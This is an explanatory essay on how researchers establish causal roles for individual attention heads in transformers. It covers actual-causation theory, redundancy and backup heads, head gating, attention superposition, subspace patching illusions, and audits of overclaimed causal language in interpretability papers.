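Suppose the parallel network computes "A or B" with three neurons: one fires for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. Only the third fires on our prompt. If we freeze the other two at 0 and switch A off, no neuron fires and the model gives "John" the higher probability. So A, which was only part of a cause when we counted just the heads as variables, becomes a cause when we also count the neurons. Halpern shows this with a forest fire started by both lightning and a match. He considers it a strength, because adding such variables shows that we care how the fire came about. The person describing a fire decides which variables to include, but a transformer's neurons exist whether or not anyone describes them, so researchers can at least check which of the possible mechanisms the model uses.

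Whether one head counts as a cause can also depend on the alternatives available to another. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, Jane is not part of the cause if Julie could have given nothing, because changing Julie's dose alone would have saved Bob. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, saving Bob requires changing both doses, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that what Jane did shouldn't depend on Julie's options.

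For heads, the "options" are the replacement vectors. Suppose the model prefers "Mary" when the signals total at least 1, and that A writes 0.5 and B writes 1. If each head is replaced with zero, A is not part of the cause. If B is instead replaced with its average output of 0.5, A is part of the cause. So a claim about one redundant head depends on how the researcher would replace the others, and a researcher who removes heads one at a time has no reason to report that.

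### Mueller's case against testing heads one at a time

Mueller argues that redundancy makes researchers systematically miss causes. Simultaneous causes of the same event are rare in everyday life, but a layer of a network contains many components that act at once, and some probably have similar effects. In his example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and a third takes input from both and predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, either of the first two may be enough to activate the third. Someone who removes them one at a time would see little change and might dismiss both.

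He treats backup heads as a case of preemption and says that ordinary ablation would find the primary head but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially, as measured backup heads do. In the toy backup network, the backup compensates fully, so removing A doesn't change the output and ablation misses both heads.

He advises both removing components when they are active and injecting high activations when they are inactive. Injection would find the idle backup, since setting B to 1 while A is off produces "Mary". Ordinary denoising would miss it, because it copies in B's output from the normal prompt, which was 0.

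#### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's other argument concerns chains of causes. Lewis held that C causes E if a chain of dependences connects them, which makes causation transitive. But dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been fine without it.

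The same can happen with heads. Suppose an early head makes a later head add 2 to the logit difference, and also makes an MLP subtract 2. The later head depends on the early head, and the answer depends on the later head, but removing the early head leaves the logit difference unchanged. Mueller cites conditions under which C must depend on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. One sufficient set requires that A can put B into any of its states and that every path from A to C goes through B. Individual heads will rarely meet these conditions because information can bypass them by many paths through the residual stream. The whole stream at the end of a layer could meet the second condition, but it is much harder to interpret than a single head.

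This affects what a circuit diagram can show about a head near the start of the circuit. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim only about two neighbouring components. But he doesn't want researchers to delete every component that fails to change the output, because they would lose the explanation of how the model builds its intermediate steps.

He illustrates this with Pythia-70M continuing numbered lists. An earlier study had broken the model's activations into interpretable features and found one in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the resulting circuit led into that feature, so the circuit didn't show what activated it. To search for local dependence, Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target in place of the model's answer. He found the missing steps, which were earlier features that detect particular numbers,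 then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. He also found an extraneous feature for numbers in citations, which probably reflects the texts he used.

### Does it help that effects are graded?

One reply is that heads raise and lower logits by degrees rather than simply causing or failing to cause an output, so even a redundant head should have a measurable effect. Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he redefined causation in terms of influence on how an event happens as well as whether it does.

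The reply works well for heads that write directly towards an answer. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Preferred name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Mary |
| A | 2 | Mary |
| B | 2 | Mary |
| A and B | −1 | John |

Although the preference for "Mary" is overdetermined, each head passes the but-for test for the exact logit difference of 5. However, almost any head will pass if we describe the effect finely enough, since removing nearly any head changes the logits slightly.

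The reply is weaker for heads that act through a later component whose response levels off. Suppose A and B each write a signal of 6, and a later head adds 4 / (1 + e^(2 − s)) to the logit difference, where s is the total signal. The later head adds 4.00 when A and B are both present, 3.93 when only one is, and 0.48 when neither is. Removing one of them lowers the logit difference by 0.07, and removing both lowers it by 3.52, so the trace of a single head is about 2 percent of the joint effect.

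Mueller replies that researchers turn graded effects back into yes-or-no verdicts by choosing a threshold and keeping only the components whose effects exceed it. With a threshold of 0.1, both heads in this example would drop out of the circuit. He adds that graded effects don't help with chains either, since A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, even when A has very little effect on the output.

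He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found preemption, as well as redundancy in general, but he thinks that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected alone.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine noising with denoising to sort the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs contribute separately. They report finding OR gates in language models and say that these typically link several backup paths for the same function.

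This supports Mueller's general worry, but it isn't clearly a case of two rocks hitting together. In the toy backup network, swapping A's output would also have no effect when noising and a full effect when denoising, which is how an input to an OR gate behaves. Chen and colleagues also warn that the two searches can misclassify adders as OR gates if they are not equally strict.

A more direct test would be to remove head A on a single prompt while freezing B at its original output. The parallel network would still rank "Mary" above "John", because B was already writing the signal, but the backup network would switch to "John". Two heads overdetermine the answer if removing either one while freezing the other has little effect, but removing both destroys the answer. Real pairs may fall between these cases, since the known backup heads in GPT-2 small already write a little towards the answer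 when the name movers are intact.

### Computing actual causes in real networks

The Halpern-Pearl definitions are hard to apply because we have to search for a test situation that reveals the cause. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) do this search exactly for small problems and find every minimal cause under the modified definition. They explain a network's prediction by its input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and use equations to describe how the features affect one another.

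The program calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a large group of test situations at once, which avoids checking each one separately. If the prediction stays the same across the whole range, the program discards the group. If the prediction changes across the whole range, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. With a limit of three minutes per case, it handled problems with up to 28 variables. About 69 percent of the predictions had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that names only one will often be incomplete.

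This is hard to apply to heads. Strobel and colleagues' features are either true or false, while a head's output is a long vector with no natural opposite, so someone has to choose what to contrast it with. Bounds also tend to widen as they pass through more layers, and in a transformer they might soon be too wide to be conclusive. The search is also large, because each variable can be part of the suspected cause, frozen or free. That gives 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations for 28 variables, and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

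The search is much smaller for a single late head. Freezing a component makes a difference only if the head can influence it. At the last token, head 9.9 can influence three MLPs and the 24 heads in the two layers above it. That leaves 2²⁷ ways of choosing what to freeze, or about 134 million, which is a lot of runs but not impossible for such a small model. For a head in the first layer, the number is about 2 × 10⁴³. If no choice shows that the output depends on the late head, the head could still be part of a larger cause, but checking this would require searching over sets of heads.

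Urbaniak and colleagues sample which variables to freeze and average the results, rather than searching exhaustively for a choice that reveals a dependence, as the Halpern-Pearl definition requires. The resulting score is graded, and they prove that under certain conditions it is above zero exactly when the variable is an actual cause. The score agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on standard cases, which included overdetermination and preemption.

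A simplified version for heads would remove the head many times, freeze a random set of later heads each time, and count how often the answer changes. In the backup network, freezing B half the time would give A a score of ½ and B a score of 0. The ½ reflects how often we chose to freeze B, so such scores are meaningful only when reported with the sampling rule. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss a dependence that appears under only a few choices of which heads to freeze, and that finding it could then take as much computation as the full search.

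### Is one definition right?

Halpern doesn't claim that his definition of causation is the right one. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, are more critical of how the field has progressed. Someone proposes a definition that fits the known examples, someone else finds a counterexample, and a revised definition follows. They argue that this process gives us little reason to trust the resulting definition in an artificial neural network, where we have no intuitions to check it against. Their own measure starts from general principles and considers all the alternative states of a system at once, but they developed it for systems with discrete states and for causes one time step back.

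Their criticism is fair, but it applies less to the simple cases. We know exactly what happened in both toy networks, and the definitions disagree because they suit different questions about the same facts. Someone who wants to delete head A needs to know what the model will do without it, and the but-for test, with everything else free to respond, predicts that correctly in both networks. The same test fails as an account of what produced "Mary" on this run, because it counts none of the heads as a cause.

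Chockler and Halpern also suggest using responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a responsibility of 1 should then be a single point of failure. But in the backup network, A has a responsibility of 1 and the model still works well without it. To measure fault tolerance, we should therefore let the backup respond, even though we should freeze it when explaining the run.

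The case where a later head cancels everything A writes is harder, because settling on a purpose doesn't resolve it. Even someone who only wants to know what produced "Mary" on this run could reasonably say that A did, since it wrote 3 towards the name, or that it didn't, since its output also triggered the later head's −3. We can't choose between these descriptions from the logit differences alone.

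## Whether a single head is the right unit

All the theories of causation above need a list of variables, and so far the variables have mostly been heads. The architecture fixes the boundaries between heads before training starts, and training doesn't have to put one function in each head. If one head has three unrelated functions, or three heads share one function, a claim that a head caused an output can be numerically correct and still describe poorly how the model works.

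### One head with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined what individual heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 do across a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found a head in an early layer that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the end of a year to its beginning (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and from the end of a long word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability").

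The three behaviours could still be one if the head represents the different tokens similarly. Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head produced the largest outputs and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. This is good evidence that the head does several things, but it is only observational. They say a more direct test would be to split the head into three parts and show that the parts together reproduce the original, but they didn't do this.

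Earlier work called another head an answer selection head because it finds the right option in multiple choice questions, but its function seems to be broader. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text was a multiple choice question. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single general function, though they can't yet describe that function precisely enough to test it.

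Multiple functions are a bigger problem for general claims about a head than for claims about a single case. At the token "776", the line width head probably performs only one of its functions, so removing it there measures the effect of that function. But the name "line width head" would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of the removal. Multiple functions also complicate control tasks. If removing a head damages both copying and addition, the head may have a separate function for each rather than one general function.

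### One function spread over several heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, use the term attention superposition for a layer in which heads have several functions and functions are spread over several heads. A small invented model shows how this can work. It has two heads and must learn three phrases: "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps". Head A attends to "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", and head B does so when it is "at" or "under". Each head always writes the same vector, because it reads only from "keep". The numbers are what the heads add to the logits of "mind", "bay" and "wraps", in that order:

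| Current word | Head A | Head B | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 3, 2, 0 | – | 3, 2, 0 | mind |
| at | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 3 | bay |
| under | – | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 | wraps |

Two heads handle three phrases. After "at", the model predicts "bay" with both heads, "wraps" without head A, and "mind" without head B. Both heads therefore pass the but-for test for "bay", although head A writes more strongly towards "mind" and head B towards "wraps". If we measure the output as the logit of "bay" minus the logit of "mind", head A seems to work against "bay", because removing it raises the difference from 1 to 2.

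*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes how Anthropic tried to force this situation by training a toy model on more patterns of this kind than it had heads. A shortage of heads had a similar effect in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), where small transformers learned several regression tasks at once. With two tasks and four heads, each task got its own pair of heads, but when there were only three heads, all of them contributed to both tasks.

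For a real language model, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. The replacement has about 6,000 small units where the original has 12 heads. Each unit writes along a single direction, and only the 64 most active units contribute at any token. Many of them have a narrow function, such as repeating the word "you" when the text repeats an earlier phrase. He and colleagues then calculated how much each original head contributes to each unit's output, and counted how many heads it takes to account for 90 percent of it:

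| Heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports that about 25 percent of units are spread across several heads, which fits this table only if "several" means three or more.

How to read the table depends on whether the units are real parts of the model's computation. He and colleagues trained the units to reproduce a layer's output with few of them active at a time, and a different training method might divide the same output differently. The shares are also based on contributions, which don't measure the effect of removing a head.

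There is less direct evidence that heads work together. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that heads in one layer of a small model had the same attention patterns on average but quite different ones on individual sequences, and that their combined effect wasn't the sum of their individual effects. The paper suggests superposition as the reason but calls its evidence preliminary.

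### Tracing attention through learned features

If heads are too coarse, researchers can look for the parts of a head's computation that matter. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) start by rewriting the residual stream as a sum of features, which are directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation with only a few of them.

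Take a head's attention score before the softmax. If the stream at the receiving position is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the stream at the source position is a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (Q fₘ) · (K gₙ)

There are further terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The influence of one feature on another in the next layer also splits up, this time into one term per head. For a source feature s and a target feature t, with strengths a_s and a_t, the term for head h is

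loading = a_s a_t · (attention weight of h) · (t · O V s)

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A small set of heads carried the name forward. Their attention scores came partly from a general search for names and partly from a search for names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they could get the same effect by suppressing the feature in fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

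This gives a more specific causal claim than removing the heads would, because the intervention changes only one reason for attending to "Sally" and leaves the rest of each head's computation unchanged. The method still uses heads as units, though, because the formula for the loading has one term per head. Kamath and colleagues also point out that explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at all the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, splitting the space that a head's queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts. High attention scores arise when features in the query and the key line up within one of these parts.

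### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, keep whole heads as their units but study all of them together. Like Voita and colleagues, they multiply each head's output by a gate G, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), but they leave the model's weights alone. They use gradient descent to find gates that minimise

loss = −log p(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The function σ⁻¹ increases with G, so a positive λ pushes the gates open and a negative λ pushes them shut. The pressure is weak, so it should mostly determine the gates of heads that make no difference to the task. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from those values, they fit the gates once with a positive λ to keep heads, which gives G⁺, and once with a negative λ to remove heads, which gives G⁻.

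| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A facilitating head stays on even under pressure to remove it, and an interfering head stays off even under pressure to keep it.

Redundant heads make these classes unstable. In the parallel network from the discussion of causation, heads A and B each write a signal, and either one is enough. When the gates are fitted under pressure to remove heads, either gate can close without harm, but the other must then stay open. If B's gate closes, A counts as facilitating and B as irrelevant. A second fit could just as well give the opposite result.

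Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times, from different random seeds, for each of three tasks on four Llama 3 models. The table gives the range across the four models, counting a head as a member of a class if its score is at least 0.5:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 51–59% |
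| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 14–47% |

On the syntax task, 72.8 percent of the heads in one model were facilitating in at least one fit, and 56.1 percent were interfering in at least one. These figures add up to 128.9 percent, so at least 28.9 percent of the heads were in both classes, almost always in different fits. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that whether a head helps or hurts depends on which others are active.

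The roles aren't arbitrary, however. In a typical syntax fit, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating. If that quarter were random in each fit, about 95 percent of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten fits. Nam and colleagues found a much lower share, 68 to 73 percent. Some of the variation may also come from imperfect fitting rather than from the model itself.

As a check, they turned heads on and off in order of score. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads did little. The fitting process had already tuned the gates to raise that probability, so these results mostly confirm that the fitting worked. Heads identified by swapping outputs between prompts, including those that Yang and colleagues linked to abstract rules, also had much higher facilitation scores than other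 heads, which is a more independent check.

Nam and colleagues also looked for gates that make a model fail when it must infer a task from examples but still succeed when it gets an instruction, and the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. On turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to block instructions cut accuracy with instructions from 98 to 0 percent, but accuracy with examples only from 98 to 92 percent. Gates meant to block examples cut accuracy with examples to 0 percent, but also accuracy with instructions to 21 percent. This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different heads, and that the separation is clearer for some tasks than for others.

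### The subspace patching illusion

Another way to look inside a component is to swap only one direction of its activation between prompts. Let u be the component's activation on the prompt under study, u′ its activation on the other prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

u + ((u′ − u) · v) v

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a v for which the swap changes the model's answer in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that the search can succeed in a component that the model doesn't use for the task.

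They explain this with a toy network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

- The first neuron equals x, but the output gives it a weight of 0. It carries the information and has no effect.
- The second neuron is always 0, but the output gives it a weight of 2. It could have an effect, but it never varies. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of neuron or direction dormant.
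- The third neuron equals x and has a weight of 1, so it does all the work.

Suppose x is 1 and we swap in activations from a run where x was 5:

| What we swap | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both the first and the second neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and the second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

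The last swap works because the two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the patch spreads that difference over the first two neurons, adding 2 to each. The second neuron, normally 0, is now 2. The output doubles this and adds the 1 from the third neuron, which gives 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same result, even though the patch never touched the route the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 tell the name movers which position to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups, but it doesn't seem to play a part in passing on the message. They searched for a direction carrying the position, first in this MLP's neurons and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed, where more than 100 percent means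 that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that the rest of the model can't read. In the residual stream, the whole activation, the direction, and the direction without its unreadable part all have similar effects. There is an even more effective direction when the MLP's weights are replaced with random ones, so the result evidently doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

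The direction in the residual stream also passed other tests. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and the name movers read from it. The most natural unit for this piece of information is arguably a direction that several heads share.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that these swaps reveal how information is distributed across neurons, and that the test for illusions can also reject correct explanations.

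They apply the test to the third neuron of the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remaining direction gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full swap. The neuron therefore loses 80 percent of its effect and looks like an illusion, even though it is solely responsible for the output.

This result depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, and they expect this to make the apparent illusion worse. But the rescaled direction gives an output of exactly 5, so the third neuron passes. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output number, both directions leave the same remainder after rescaling. The toy network therefore illustrates how an illusion can arise but can't be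 used to check whether this test detects one.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiment on GPT-2. Swapping the direction in the MLP reversed the model's preference on only 4.2 percent of prompts, compared with 74.8 percent for the one in the residual stream. They regard 4.2 percent as a failure to find any structure, but Makelov and colleagues argue that removing 46.7 percent of the logit difference is a lot for one component.

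Much of the disagreement is about what the swap is supposed to establish. It shows that the second neuron can change the output. But on the run being explained, that neuron was 0 and contributed nothing. "Illusion" therefore seems a fair word when the swap is used to find what caused a particular output, even if the proposed test for an illusion needs more care.

### Where a fact is "located" and where editing works

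The same problem affects claims that a fact is stored in a particular place. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers restore activations at different layers to see which ones bring back a fact such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit when changing a fact. As Makelov and colleagues describe the finding, an edit can succeed even in weights that supposedly don't contain the fact.

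Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. The edits in question change an MLP's output matrix W by adding the product of two vectors, a and b:

W′ = W + a bᵀ

They proved that for every swap along one direction in the MLP's neurons, some edit of this form produces the same MLP output at the token where the swap is made. They then found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed which fact the model recalled, although swapping the MLP's entire activation had a negligible effect. The matching edits worked about as well as the swaps. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. This doesn't prove that the edits in the 2023 study worked that way.

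In the toy network, the second neuron is always 0 because the weight from x into it is 0. If we change that weight to 1, the output becomes 3x. Editing this neuron therefore changes what the network does, even though the copying didn't happen there.

Saying that information is "located in" a component can therefore mean that the component carries the information in a normal run, or that changing the component changes the answer. A successful edit is evidence only for the second meaning. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly that head 9.6 is not necessarily the mechanism just because replacing its output shifts the answer.

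### The case for heads as units

Heads have an advantage over learned features and directions because researchers don't have to find them. The architecture specifies where a head begins and ends, so a researcher can't adjust its boundaries until an experiment works. The misleading swap in the toy network set the first two neurons to 3 and 2, a combination the network never produces by itself. Swapping a head's entire output avoids that problem.

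A head is also a real unit in the model's computation. It has one set of attention weights, so it applies the same weight to everything it moves from one position to another. A head with three functions can't put most of its attention on a different token for each one at the same time.

He and colleagues' results partly support this. Each of their units writes along a single direction, but groups of 64 units share queries and keys. Performance fell sharply when a layer had fewer sets of queries and keys than the original layer had heads. Freezing the queries and keys at the original heads' values left 12.4 percent of the variation in a layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3 percent when they were trained from random values. He and colleagues emphasise that the trained versions did better, but the small gap also suggests that the original heads' queries and keys are a reasonable way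 to select which positions to read from.

Some behaviours depend on very few heads. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each of the 144 heads contributes to induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest score was 0.89. In Li and colleagues' experiment with counted letters, zeroing one head removed nine-tenths of a small effect.

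The induction result also shows that the answer can depend on the level of detail. Head 5.0 dominates induction as a whole, but He et al.'s unit for repeating "you" is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. "Head 5.0 does most of the induction in this model" is therefore a reasonable summary of the first measurement, but it doesn't imply that head 5.0 contributed most when the model repeated "you".

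## How well published causal claims match their evidence

A researcher who removes head 9.9 and sees the logit difference fall can report that result or make the stronger claim that head 9.9 "performs" indirect object identification (IOI). Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and both teams tried to measure how common this is.

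### Claims that are stronger than the method

Joshi and colleagues sort methods and claims by Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). They argue that researchers regularly use evidence from one level to support a claim at a higher one. In one of their examples, a researcher trains a simple classifier to read sentiment from a model's activations in layer 12, and it classifies 92 percent of new texts correctly. The claim "the model represents sentiment" suggests that the model uses this information, but the result shows only that an outside classifier can find it there.

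A pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned one level to the method behind each claim and one to the claim's wording, with some human oversight. Attention plots and trained classifiers counted as association, and ablation and activation patching as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" as the highest level.

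| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level or lower | 86 | 46.5% | – |
| One level higher | 76 | 41.1% | activation patching reported as finding "the circuit" |
| Two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% | a classifier's success reported as what the model "encodes" |

Overall, 53.5 percent of the claims went beyond what their method could support (95 percent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 percent). The average was 64 percent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 percent for applied work. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

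The figure is less reliable than it looks. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models classify the same claims and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below their target of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and when it reclassified the same claims with a fixed prompt and no human guidance, its rate fell from 53.5 to 41.9 percent.

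The coding rules also raise the figure. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, although it may only mean the circuit that the researchers found. Without the claims that exceeded their method only because of such conventional phrases, the rate is 47 percent. The rules also conflict with Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers, which lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Under the checklist's classification, many of the two-level gaps would disappear.

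Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how a reader could interpret the words, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The study is decent evidence that the field uses strong causal words loosely, but it isn't good evidence for any particular percentage.

### Missing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for something else, namely whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out the rivals, and an identification assumption is a condition that must hold for it to do so. For activation patching they list three:

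- The components under test cover every route by which the behaviour could arise.
- The swap doesn't activate a dormant route.
- The measure of the output captures the behaviour in question.

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one person coded ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI task. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four didn't state them. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included a partial check. Lin and Liu judged that in five papers, the researchers offered a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say the results don't show how common the problem is in the field.

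Two people then coded 30 papers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was modest:

| What the coders judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 0.56 |
| Whether there is a test that could refute an assumption | 0.52 |
| Whether a score stands in for stated assumptions | 0.43 |
| How fully the paper states its assumptions | 0.26 |

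In 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders, a score was used in place of assumptions. Neither coder recorded a section on identification assumptions in any of the papers, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result.

The finding that no paper had a section on assumptions is one of the weakest, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Abstracts don't have such sections, so a count of zero was nearly guaranteed. The evidence that these sections are missing comes from the first ten papers, where the coder also searched the main text.

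Researchers can also test an assumption without giving it its own section. Wang and colleagues defined completeness, tested it, and reported sets of heads for which their circuit failed the test. Lin and Liu nevertheless complain that they never stated the assumption that their circuit covers every route to the answer. Lin and Liu also criticise them for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' point about dormant pathways, which came out a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

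Lin and Liu's proposal is sensible and takes little work. They want researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. Economists already expect something like this of one another, and although they still have disputes, it makes clear what the disputes are about.

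### Several explanations for the same results

Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "validation is not identification". A high score shows that an explanation fits the results, but another explanation may fit them equally well. For example, Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the IOI task was no more faithful than one with 13 heads.

The same can happen with single heads. The parallel and backup networks from the discussion of causation give the same results as each other when we remove head A, head B, or both. Telling the two networks apart requires a further experiment with B frozen.

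In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted, and 85 parts gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these parts as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

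They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different recipes for building XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps when they swapped values between inputs. Both recipes fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

The median number of explanations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, so a language model, which performs many tasks, may allow fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be misleading, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

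In GPT-2, different small sets of connections seem able to do the IOI task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the model's roughly 32,500 connections for a small set that can do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but with either one the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Over 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

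Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in normal use. This goes further than their evidence, because the intact model may not rely on a set of connections that works in isolation. For example, their smallest set has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. By itself, this set favours the right name on 86.7 percent of prompts.

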